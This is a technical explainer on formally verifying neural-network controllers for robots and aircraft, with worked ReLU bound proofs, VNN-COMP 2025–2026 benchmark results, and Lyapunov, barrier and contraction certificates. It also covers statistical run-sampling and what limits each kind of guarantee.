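They therefore tested the networks in 10,000 simulated runs. The networks collided in 0.2% of the runs, and their results on the other safety measures tested were within 0.6 percentage points of the tree's. That is good evidence, but it comes from sampling, which can be done without a tree. The agreement figure also seems to come from states that the networks reached. A tree may reach different states, which is why VIPER includes its fifth step.

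Faults in the tree don't reliably carry over to the network either. The missed ball in simplified Pong was a fault of the tree, not the network. Bastani and colleagues point out that they cannot know whether the network has other faults.

Deploying the tree itself removes this gap, because it no longer matters whether the tree agrees with the network. In the drone study, some uncertainty would remain because the proof uses estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error from these estimates at 1.68 percentage points. That error alone exceeds the 1% limit, so they are wrong to say that the total stays well below it.

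### Tests with people

Few of these claims about readability rest on tests with people. Wang and colleagues judged explanations by their length and by how many new concepts they introduce, because an earlier experiment had linked these measures to people's response times and satisfaction. They did not ask anyone to read the trees in their own study.

CW-Net is a driving system that explains a self-driving car's behaviour in terms of concepts people understand, and studies of it have measured how well people predict what the car will do. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes an online study with nine experts from the car company Motional and 30 non-experts, and a second study with 99 participants. The second study compared the explanations with plain information about speed and steering. People predicted the car's behaviour better with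 the explanations, including during surprising events. It is unknown whether this prevents crashes.

These results suggest that explanations can help people predict what a robot will do without making its controller smaller. They don't show whether people could find or repair a missing case. Researchers could test this for small controllers by hiding a fault in a tree and in a 19-neuron network and timing people's search for it.

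## What can be proved about a network, and how does the cost grow with its size?

In the simplified Pong game, a proof tool found the missing case in a tree that a person could read in a minute. Similar tools work on neural networks that nobody can read. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and the tool tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. Such a proof covers one command at a time, not the behaviour of the closed loop.

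### A proof by hand

The capped cart-pole rule becomes a network with two inputs and two ReLU units if it also responds to the pole's angular velocity ω:

u = 40θ + 10ω

F = ReLU(u + 10) − ReLU(u − 10) − 10

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the push F never exceeds 10 newtons when the lean θ is between 0 and 0.3 radians and ω is between 0 and 0.5 radians per second.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the smallest and largest possible values through the network. Here u lies between 0 and 17. The first unit receives 10 to 27, so it is always on and outputs 10 to 27. The second receives −10 to 7, so it is unstable, meaning that it can be on or off, and it outputs 0 to 7. The largest possible push is therefore

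27 − 0 − 10 = 17 newtons

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first unit outputs 27 only when u is 17, while the second outputs 0 only when u is 10 or less. Interval bounds are computed for each unit separately, so they combine two values that never occur together.

The remedy is to split the problem on the unstable unit.

- If the second unit is off, u is at most 10, and F = (u + 10) − 0 − 10 = u. The push is at most 10 newtons.
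- If it is on, F = (u + 10) − (u − 10) − 10 = 10 newtons exactly.

Every input in the set falls into one of these cases, so the property holds for all of them.

### From two cases to 2ᵏ

If the pole may also lean and swing to the left by the same amounts, u ranges from −17 to 17 and both units are unstable, which gives four on/off combinations. The first unit can't be off while the second is on, because the first is off only when u is −10 or less and the second is on only when u is above 10. The other three combinations correspond to the rule's three linear regions.

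Each additional unstable unit can double the number of combinations, so k unstable units can create 2ᵏ combinations. If all 64 units of a 32×32 network were unstable, a program that checked a million combinations per second would need about 585,000 years. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the obstacle for general-purpose solvers that treat every unit as an either/or choice. A practical verifier has to rule out large groups of combinations without checking them one by one.

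Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every network. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network once, but a fast method for finding one in any network that has one would also solve a huge family of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

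One of these is 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each clause lists three conditions on true/false variables, at least one of which must hold. A ReLU network can represent this puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Further units reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A solution to the puzzle is then a counterexample to the claim that no valid input satisfies every clause.

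The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size and doesn't show how common they are. Even networks built from 3-SAT puzzles can be easy to verify. The annual competition for verification tools includes 100 such networks, made from random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved them all. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because random puzzles of this size are also easy for dedicated 3-SAT solvers. But researchers have to measure how much computation it typically takes to verify robot controllers.

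### ACAS Xu

The first well-known measurements came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose prototype used 45 neural networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the situation and returns a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a set value when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

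Their solver, Reluplex, delays splitting units as long as possible. In the hand-worked example, it would search for a push above 10 newtons, at first treating each unit's input and output as unrelated. It might try u = 17 with the second unit outputting 0, which gives a push of 17 newtons. But that unit receives 7 and must output 7, so the solver would correct the output. The push then falls to 10 newtons and is no longer a counterexample. The solver splits a unit only when such corrections keep failing. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), this often lets it disregard many of the units, which cause most of the difficulty. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

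The original checks were still slow, taking from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now uses 186 of these checks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026 three tools solved all of them, and the winner took about two seconds for many of the proofs. Some of that speed comes from newer hardware, including graphics processors. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47, so these networks can be easy to verify and still be incorrect.

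### How alpha-beta-CROWN works

The winner in both 2025 and 2026 was alpha-beta-CROWN, which a team led from the University of Illinois develops. It replaces interval bounds with linear ones. Suppose an unstable unit receives an input z between a negative number l and a positive number m. Its output then lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the hand-worked example the first unit is always on, so F = u − ReLU(u − 10). The lower line for the second unit gives

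F ≤ u − α(u − 10) ≤ 17 − 7α

This bound is 17 newtons with α = 0, which is as useless as before, and 10 newtons with α = 1, which proves the property without a split. Unlike intervals, the lines represent how both units depend on u. The program adjusts the slopes of all the unstable units together to make the final bound as tight as possible.

In larger networks even the best slopes may leave the bound too loose. The program then uses branch and bound:

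1. Compute a bound for the whole set of inputs, and stop if it proves the property.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and split the problem into an "on" half and an "off" half.
3. Compute a new bound for each half, and discard any half in which the property is proved.
4. Split the remaining parts again, until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

This avoids checking most of the 2ᵏ cases separately because one bound can settle many at once. In a network with 64 unstable units, a bound that succeeds after two splits covers 2⁶² cases.

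Each split also adds a condition that can tighten the bound, and the "beta" in the name refers to this part of the method. In the "off" half of the example, F equals u and u is at most 10. This means β(10 − u) is never negative when β ≥ 0, so F ≤ u + β(10 − u). With β = 1, the bound is 10 newtons.

The same approach works for the tanh networks that Cao and colleagues used. The program encloses each unit's curve between two lines and splits the unit's input range so that the lines fit the curve more closely.

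SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competitor, uses the same library for its linear bounds but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved all of them, which gives some idea of how much the splitting contributes.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. They scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks, and alpha-beta-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, solving 94% of the 3,373 problems. Vibecheck followed with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726, while nine other tools scored less.

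A team at Stony Brook University built the new tool Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main track, while NeuralSAT had 94 wrong or unsupported answers and even alpha-beta-CROWN had one. Verifiers are large programs that can contain bugs, so the organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

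Six of the benchmarks involve controllers or similar networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved every problem in all six.

| Benchmark | What the tools check | Parameters | Inputs | Share solved by the winner, 2026 | Tools that solved everything in 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu_2023 | Collision-avoidance advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 100% | 1 | 3 |
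| linearizenn_2024 | Whether an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to simple linear rules | 203,000 | 4 | 100% | 6 | 9 |
| lsnc_relu | Stability of a simulated flat (2D) quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| tllverifybench_2023 | Output limits for networks built from linear pieces | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026 | A cruise-control network | Not given | Not given | 100% | New in 2026 | 1 |

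(The counts for linearizenn and tllverifybench include SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't prove that a property holds.)

The total scores don't show how much the tools improved, since the main track had only 16 benchmarks in 2025. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that alpha-beta-CROWN had already solved everything in the five older benchmarks in this table. The other tools made most of the progress. Vanderbilt University's NNV went from 59% to 95% on ACAS Xu, and PyRAT went from 67% to 92% on cersyve.

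These results suggest that a controller doesn't have to be tiny for this kind of proof. The ACAS Xu networks have almost five times as many units as a 32×32 controller and about ten times as many parameters as the cart-pole version of that controller. Shrinking it to 2×2 might help an auditor, but would probably cut verification time by only seconds per property.

### What makes a network expensive to verify

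The smallest network in the table was one of the hardest to verify. Only two tools solved all 80 problems in its benchmark, lsnc_relu, and the next best solved 11%. An image classifier in the table has 138 million parameters, about 500,000 times as many, but alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems and three other tools solved at least 83% of them.

Much of the difference comes from the width of the input set. In some of the image problems, only one pixel changes, so most units stay on or stay off across the whole set. The quadrotor problems cover ring-shaped regions of the quadrotor's possible states. The hand-worked example shows the same effect. If the lean is at most 0.1 radians instead of 0.3, u is at most 9, the second unit is always off, and interval bounds prove the property immediately.

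A proof that covers only a narrow range of inputs may be of little use to a robot. In another benchmark, a camera in a room moves about a hundredth of a millimetre, and the tools check whether a network still recognises the object in view. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 99 of these 100 problems, for networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But a working robot moves its camera much further, and its controller needs a guarantee for all the states the robot may enter.

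The number of inputs matters because a verifier can also split the input set. Cutting each input's range into ten parts gives 100 small boxes for two inputs, 10,000 for a cart-pole's four and a trillion for a quadrotor's twelve. This helps to explain why five tools could handle all the tllverifybench networks, which have only two inputs. (Their parameter count is also misleading, because the organisers store them in a format that fills them with zeros.)

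Depth makes bounds looser because each layer adds to the errors of the previous one. Suppose that x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer replaces them with x + y and x − y. Two such layers produce 2x and 2y, which lie between −2 and 2. Interval bounds give −4 to 4, because they are calculated as if the two values in each layer were independent. After ten layers, the interval bounds are 32 times too wide. Linear bounds avoid this error but add a smaller one at each unstable unit, and those errors also build up.

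Unstable units can make a network harder to verify even if its behaviour stays the same. In the hand-worked example, the always-on unit ReLU(u + 10) could be replaced with

15 + ReLU(u − 5) − ReLU(5 − u)

The network would give the same command for every input in the set, but it would have three unstable units instead of one and up to eight cases instead of two. The relusplitter benchmark modifies real networks in this way. In 2025 the best tool solved 78% of the benchmark's problems. In 2026 two tools solved every problem, though the organisers had chosen a different set.

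Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard networks for different tasks are to verify. Within one task, size still matters because a larger network has more units that could be unstable.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, for example by penalising unstable units. But a stable unit doesn't switch on or off within the chosen input set, so it can't change how the controller responds there. If every unit were stable, the controller would be a single weighted sum across that set. In the capped rule, a strong enough penalty could remove the unit that limits the force, as pruning could.

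A second approach penalises weights so that many of them become zero. If a unit has 32 inputs, each uncertain by 0.1, and all its weights are 1, its sum is uncertain by 3.2. With four non-zero weights, the sum is uncertain by 0.4, so the unit is less likely to be unstable. Such a network is also quicker to read but carries the same risk as a pruned one.

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds directly. At each step, the computer calculates a bound on the network's worst result over a small set around each training example. It then minimises a mixture of two errors:

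L = (1 − κ) L(attack) + κ L(bound)

L(attack) is the error on the worst inputs that a quick search can find, L(bound) is the error implied by the bound, and κ sets the balance between the two. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. For each network, alpha-beta-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the network's classification.

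| Largest change per pixel | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Networks trained only for accuracy get well over 90% of these images right, so the loss of accuracy is considerable, especially with the larger pixel changes. The table also allows a fairly direct comparison of network widths. With changes of up to 2/255, the wider network was slightly more accurate, but it had more than twice as many timeouts and a smaller share of images with a proof. With changes of up to 8/255, width made almost no difference to the timeouts. How much harder a larger network is to verify therefore depends on how it was trained.

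Training for verifiability may reduce the performance of a controller with a few inputs less than that of an image classifier with 3,072. The quadrotor controller in lsnc_relu was trained with a form of certified training, and 68 of its 80 properties held. Cersyve contains two versions of each safety certificate, one of them fine-tuned. Half of its 12 properties held, probably those of the fine-tuned versions. Neither benchmark compares these networks with ones trained only for performance, so it remains unclear how much performance a controller loses.

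### Real numbers and rounded ones

The proof in the hand-worked example uses exact arithmetic, but a robot's processor rounds. When the second unit is on, the exact push is 10 newtons. With 32-bit numbers, rounding in the first sum could make it about a millionth of a newton larger. That would not affect any motor, but the code running on the robot would violate the property "at most 10 newtons".

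The order of operations also affects the result. In common 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of one millionth, and fifth and sixth place swapped between the two scorings.

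For 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed an output limit by up to 0.0001, but didn't count them as evidence against another tool's proof. On the cruise-control benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples for the 50 problems, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one problem must therefore have received both a proof and a counterexample, but none of the three tools lost points on this benchmark.

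Verifiers also round, so the true bound may be slightly higher than the one they report. PyRAT can account for its own rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also leave a margin. If the reported bound is 10 newtons and they set the limit at 10.1, which the motor can safely deliver, a rounding error of a millionth doesn't matter.

A margin on the output helps less when a network chooses between actions. ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score, so if two scores are almost equal, a tiny rounding error can change the advisory. The engineer has to prove either that the scores always differ by more than the rounding error or that both advisories are acceptable.

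## What can be proved about the robot in motion?

A controller can give a sensible command in every state and still let the robot fall. Imagine a balancing robot so simple that one number describes it, its lean x in degrees. Gravity tips it faster the further it leans, and the controller's command u adds to the rate of tipping:

rate of change of x = x + u

The controller sets u to −2x, capped at the motor's limit of 10 degrees per second in either direction. A real robot also has an angular velocity, which this example leaves out. Two ReLU units are enough to build this controller, as with the cart-pole's capped rule. The tools from the previous section would quickly prove that it always pushes against the lean and never exceeds the motor's limit.

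Both properties still hold when the robot leans 12 degrees. But at that angle, gravity tips it at 12 degrees per second and the motor can counter at most 10, so the robot falls. No controller could prevent this, so a proof about single commands can't rule out the fall.

How often the controller updates its command also matters. If it updates only once every 1.2 seconds and the robot is leaning 1 degree to the right, it pushes left for too long, and the robot ends up leaning 1.3 degrees to the left. The next push takes it to 1.7 degrees on the right. The swings grow even though every command was correct when the controller issued it. With fifty updates a second, each update removes about 2% of the lean and the robot settles.

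An engineer therefore has to state what must hold over time. Manganaris and colleagues describe a notation for this, signal temporal logic. In it, the cart-pole's position limit becomes

□[0,10] (0.35 − |p| ≥ 0)

where p is the cart's position in metres and the box means "at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds". The notation also gives each run a score, which here is the smallest value that 0.35 − |p| takes during the run. If the cart never strays more than 0.25 m from the centre, the score is 0.10, the same as the safety margin in the first section.

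### Reachable sets

A score describes one run, while a reachable set covers many runs at once. It contains every state the robot could be in at a given time, from any allowed start. If none of the sets up to ten seconds touches a forbidden state, the robot is safe for ten seconds. A tool computes them as follows:

1. Begin with a box that contains all the starting states.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in the box.
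3. Use the equations of motion to bound the states that those commands can lead to one cycle later.
4. Draw a new box around those states and repeat.

Each new box contains every state the robot can reach, and usually some it can't. The tool has to include these extra states in its calculation for the next cycle, so the excess tends to grow.

Suppose the balancing robot starts with a lean of 4 to 5 degrees, and the true lean shrinks by a tenth in each 0.1-second cycle. After one cycle, it is between 3.6 and 4.5 degrees. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range. Gravity alone would increase the lean to between 4.4 and 5.5 degrees, and the motor reduces it by 0.8 to 1.0 degrees, which leaves 3.4 to 4.7. The lower bound of 3.4 degrees combines the smallest lean with the strongest push, even though the controller pushes hardest at the largest lean.

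After seven cycles, the true lean is between 1.9 and 2.4 degrees, while the computed range runs from −1.0 to 5.3. After eleven cycles, the true lean is below 1.6 degrees, but the computed range extends past 10 degrees and the tool can no longer rule out a fall.

This is an example of the dependency problem. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) illustrates it by writing one formula in two ways that are equal for any exact inputs. Over the same input ranges, however, interval arithmetic bounds the first version between −5.75 and 1.5 and the second between −5 and 0. The proof needs a result that is never positive, so it succeeds only with the second version.

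Tools can reduce the excess by using shapes that keep some of the links between quantities, such as zonotopes, which are boxes with slanted sides. Taylor models, which use polynomials, are tighter still but take more computation. For the balancing robot, a tool that preserves the relation u = −2x gets the exact answer.

A calculation that covers ten seconds of motion proves nothing about what happens afterward, unless a later set of possible states fits entirely inside an earlier one. In that case, the robot stays within states the tool has already covered, so the guarantee lasts indefinitely.

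### Lyapunov functions

A certificate proves how the robot will behave without following its motion step by step. The oldest kind, a Lyapunov function V, assigns a number to every state, like the height of a ball in a bowl. V must be zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing as the robot moves. If V meets these conditions, the robot will approach the target whatever path it takes.

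For the balancing robot, try V = x². Its rate of change is 2x times the rate of change of x.

- For leans of up to 5 degrees, the motor is within its limit. The lean changes at a rate of x − 2x = −x, so V changes at −2x², which is negative unless the robot is upright.
- For leans to the right of between 5 and 10 degrees, the motor is at its limit. V changes at 2x(x − 10), which is also negative. Leans to the left give the same result.
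- At 10 degrees V stops falling, and beyond that it rises.

The verified operating region is therefore every lean below 10 degrees. In this case the certificate covers every state from which the robot can recover, but certificates usually cover only some of those states.

With several state variables, V can decrease even as the robot's state leaves the box in which the solver checked V. The proof therefore covers only the states where V is below some level, and that whole region has to fit inside the box.

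This requirement can exclude most of the box. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained one network as the controller and another as V. For a pendulum with two states, the verified region filled 72% of the box. For a cart-pole, it filled 5.4% of a box that extends 0.9 m and 0.4 radians either side of the target. Part of the drop is geometric, since an ellipse that touches all four sides of a rectangle fills 79% of it, while the equivalent shape in four dimensions fills 31%. Both regions were still far larger than those of a standard linear controller, whose regions filled 23% of the pendulum's box and 0.2% of the cart-pole's.

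A larger certificate helped very little. Adding two layers to V increased the cart-pole's region from 5.36% to 5.43% of the box, but proving that V decreases took 78 seconds instead of 13.

### Barrier functions

When a robot only has to avoid forbidden states and doesn't have to reach a target, a barrier function B is enough to prove it safe. B must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every forbidden state, and wherever B is zero, the robot's motion must increase it. The robot can't reach a forbidden state because B would first have to fall below zero, and the motion makes B rise whenever it gets to zero.

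For the balancing robot, B = 81 − x² works, where x is the lean in degrees. At a lean of 9 degrees, B is zero and rises at 18 per second, so the robot can't pass 9 degrees if it starts below that. This doesn't show that it ever comes upright.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, work through a case with two states, x₁ and x₂. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and has to avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on the point (2, 2). They use B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on a circle of radius 1 that separates the starting states from the disc. Under their controller, B changes at the rate

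2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5) x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁) x₂²

On the circle, the first two terms add up to at least 1, the next is at least −0.7, and the last is never negative. B therefore rises there at a rate of at least 0.3, so the system can't cross the circle.

A large language model proposed the barrier and the controller, which is a short formula rather than a neural network. Because the model can be wrong, separate programs check everything it proposes. General-purpose solvers quickly proved three of the four conditions but could not prove the one above within the 30-second limit. The language model then wrote a proof of it in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. The checker accepted the model's third attempt.

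The system verified 81 of 105 test problems this way. *LLM2Cert* also reports that researchers mostly test on small systems that suit their solvers. Of 233 published entries considered for the test set, only 29 had five or more states, and 7 of those remained after duplicates, near-duplicates and cases outside the paper's scope were removed. High success rates on the older problems are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods work on robots with many joints.

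### Contraction metrics

Contraction suits a robot that follows a path rather than settling into a single target state. It means that any two motions of the robot get closer together. If they start a distance d apart, they are at most e^(−ct)·d apart after t seconds, where c is the contraction rate. One of the two motions can be the planned path, so the robot converges on it.

Contraction requires the gap between any two motions to shrink, which is a stronger requirement than the one for a Lyapunov function. If two copies of the balancing robot lean by 2 and 4 degrees, both leans shrink in proportion, and so does the gap. If they lean by 6 and 9 degrees, the leans shrink at 4 and 1 degrees per second, so the gap widens at first, although both robots end up upright. With ordinary distance, contraction holds only up to 5 degrees. A contraction metric measures distance differently in different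 states, which can enlarge the region where contraction holds.

Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller and a metric together for a simulated quadrotor with ten states. The controller has two hidden layers of 32 units and about 2,900 parameters. Along each axis, the certified region covers positions up to 10 metres from the centre and speeds up to 5 metres per second. It also covers tilts of up to 22.5 degrees and headings of up to 90 degrees either way. Training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

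They check a condition on a 10-by-10 matrix whose entries can each vary within a range. Trying every combination of extreme values would take more than 10³⁰ checks. A theorem from 1994 cuts this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for each part of the region. But the number doubles with every extra state. A humanoid with 30 joints has at least 60 states, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need about 10¹⁸ checks for each part.

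The guarantee has two large gaps. It applies only while the quadrotor is inside the region, and it doesn't prove that the quadrotor stays there. In simulation, some flights left the region and came back. The guarantee also puts no limit on the commands. In the balancing example, the motor's limit is the only reason the robot can't recover from 12 degrees, so omitting such limits can make a region look much larger than it is.

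### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

Nobody knows in advance which V will work for a learned controller. The usual answer is to train the controller and the certificate together, look for states where the conditions fail, and train again on those states. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, set out one version:

1. Train V to resemble a simple bowl, which gives the search a sensible start.
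2. Train the controller and V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V is not positive or does not fall.
3. Search quickly for states that break the conditions, add them to the training set, and repeat step 2 until the search finds none.
4. Ask a solver to check every state outside a small ball around the target. If it reports a possible violation, add states from that area and return to step 2.
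5. Inside the ball, analyse a linear approximation of the robot. If the resulting guarantee doesn't cover the whole ball, return to step 2.

The quick search in step 3 saves time, but only the solver in step 4 covers every state. The ball is needed because V and its rate of change both approach zero at the target, so even slightly loose bounds prevent the solver from determining their signs there.

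Hu and colleagues used this method in simulation to hold an iron ball in the air with an electromagnet. The checked region extends 1.5 millimetres above and below the target height. The weak point in the guarantee is step 5, which needs a limit on how sharply the robot's equations curve inside the ball of states. They estimate this limit from a dense sample of states, so that part of the argument is not strictly proved. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by claiming only that the robot gets close to the target and stays close.

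The loop may also never finish. A failure is hard to interpret because it may mean that the controller is unsafe, that the search missed a valid V for a safe controller, or that the solver ran out of time.

Certificates also complicate what counts as a small controller, because a certificate can be larger than the controller itself. In the largest example from Wei and colleagues, the controller has 32 hidden units and the certificate, V, has 128. An auditor doesn't have to understand V, because the solver checks it, but does have to trust the solver.

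### How large the certified systems are

| Source | Simulated system | States | Hidden units: controller, certificate | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Magnetic levitation | 3 | 80, 80 | Inside a box of ±1.5 mm in height | Not given |
| Wei and colleagues | Flat (2D) quadrotor | 6 | 32, 128 | Inside a box of ±0.4 m sideways and ±0.3 radians of tilt | 8.4 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues | Four-joint factory arm | 8 | 32, 128 | Inside a box of 0.5 to 0.6 radians either way at the rotating joints | 9.5 hours |
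| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | 64, 64 | ±10 m, with tilts up to 22.5 degrees | 10.7 minutes, with training |

(The times for Wei and colleagues are for proving that V falls, on a fast graphics processor.)

The time a proof takes depends more on the number of states than on the size of the networks. In the examples from Wei and colleagues, the proof took 13 seconds for the cart-pole, which has four states. It took about 38 times as long for six states, and 68 times as long for eight as for six. Adding two layers to the cart-pole's certificate multiplied the time by six. Specialised methods also matter. In the same comparison, alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the competition in the previous section, gave a usable answer about whether V falls only for the pendulum.

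The ten-state quadrotor's certificate took minutes and the eight-state arm's took hours, but the two problems differ in more than the number of states. The arm's certificate proves more, because it accounts for the motors' limits and a disturbance and guarantees that the arm stays in the region. The quadrotor's equations are also simpler, because only three of its ten states, the thrust and two tilt angles, enter them in a nonlinear way. In an arm, the position of one joint changes how hard it is to move the others.

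Engineers who want to prove properties of a robot's motion gain more from a body that can be described with few numbers than from shrinking a network that already has only a few dozen units.

### How model error enters a proof

All these certificates depend on the equations of motion. If the equations are slightly wrong, an engineer can treat the error in the proof as a disturbance d of limited size. The certificate must then hold for every d within that limit.

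Suppose that something the model leaves out, such as wind, adds up to 1 degree per second to the balancing robot's rate of tipping. In the worst case it always pushes outwards. For small leans, V then changes at

−2x² + 2|x|

which is negative only if the lean is more than 1 degree. For large leans, V changes at 2|x|(|x| − 9), which is negative only below 9 degrees. The verified region has shrunk from 10 degrees to 9, and the proof now shows only that the robot comes within 1 degree of upright.

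| Largest disturbance (degrees per second) | Robot recovers from leans below | Robot settles within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 degrees | 0 degrees |
| 1 | 9 degrees | 1 degree |
| 3 | 7 degrees | 3 degrees |
| 5 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Beyond 9 degrees, the motor is too weak to overcome gravity and the wind together, so no controller can enlarge the region from which the robot recovers, however many units its network has. A stronger motor would enlarge that region. A better controller could still narrow the range in which the robot settles.

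Wei and colleagues describe the same step for robots in general. They treat the difference between the true and assumed equations as the disturbance, and note that the guarantee is only as reliable as the limit on that difference. Finding that limit is a separate problem, which they leave to others.

The disturbances in the examples are small. For the factory arm, whose links weigh 4 kg in total, the proof allows a vertical force at the tip of up to 0.025 newtons, about the weight of 2.5 grams. Picking up a pencil would exceed that limit. For the flat quadrotor, which weighs 2 kg, the proof allows a wind force of up to about the weight of 0.6 grams. The proofs don't cover larger disturbances, though the real machines might cope with much more.

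Hu and colleagues take the limit from data. They record how the robot moves, assume each measurement is off by at most a known amount, and require V to fall for every model that could have produced the recording. For a pendulum, 50 noisy measurements were enough. The method needs a complete list of the terms that might appear in the equations, such as the angular velocity and the sine of the angle. If the hinge has a kind of friction that isn't on the list, the proof doesn't cover the real pendulum.

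More data made the guarantee weaker. The method limits the total error in the recording, and that total grows with every measurement, so the set of possible models has to allow for more noise. The proof still worked with 1,000 measurements, but the analysis in step 5 could guarantee only a smaller radius around the target.

A disturbance limit covers an error that always pushes the same way, such as one caused by a weak motor, if the error is small enough. Zero-average noise, like that in the crashed quadrotor's simulated tests, does not cover this kind of error.

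### Sampling whole runs

Statistical verification, which the first section introduced, needs no certificate, only a simulator and a test that marks each run as a pass or a failure. To support a failure probability of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, it takes n independent runs without a failure, where

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With both δ and ε at 1%, this is 4.605 divided by 0.01005, or 458.2, hence the 459 runs in the first section.

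| Failure probability at most | Runs for 99% confidence | Runs for 99.9% confidence | Simulated time at 99%, with ten-second runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 688 | 1.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 6,905 | 13 hours |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million | 533 days |

Raising the confidence level takes little extra testing, but showing that the failure probability is lower takes much more. A fast simulator can run 533 days of motion in much less time, while a physical robot would need the full 533 days.

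Neither the number of states nor the size of the network affects the number of runs, but as the number of states grows, certificates soon require too much computation.

If one of the 459 runs fails, the engineer can't leave it out or simply repeat it. A plan that allows for one failure needs 662 runs from the start. Testing many controllers also weakens the claim. If the engineer tests a hundred controllers that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, about one will pass all 459 runs by luck.

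An engineer can extend the result to a mix of cases that differs somewhat from the simulator's. If no situation is more than ten times as common in real use as in the simulator, a 1% limit on the failure rate becomes a 10% limit. The result gives no limit for situations that the simulator never produces.

Controllers that passed this kind of check have flown a real quadrotor, with the mixed results described earlier. The learned certificates from Wei, Harapanahalli, Hu and their colleagues have been tested only in simulated flights and movements.

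### Transformers, diffusion policies and open-ended tasks

The certified robots in the table have at most ten states, known or partly known equations, and networks with at most 128 hidden units. A household robot like those π0.7 controls has none of these advantages. Its commands depend on camera images, so a proof would need equations that compute every pixel from the positions of the robot and everything in the kitchen, and nobody has such equations for a real kitchen.

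The networks' outputs are also harder to bound. Many of these robots use transformers, which compare parts of the input by repeatedly multiplying uncertain quantities together, and bounds on such products widen quickly. A diffusion policy turns random numbers into a movement by passing them through a network several times. Verifying it is like verifying a much deeper network with extra random inputs, and the verifier has to repeat the analysis for every command. Wei and colleagues describe scaling to systems with very many states as an open problem even for their small networks.

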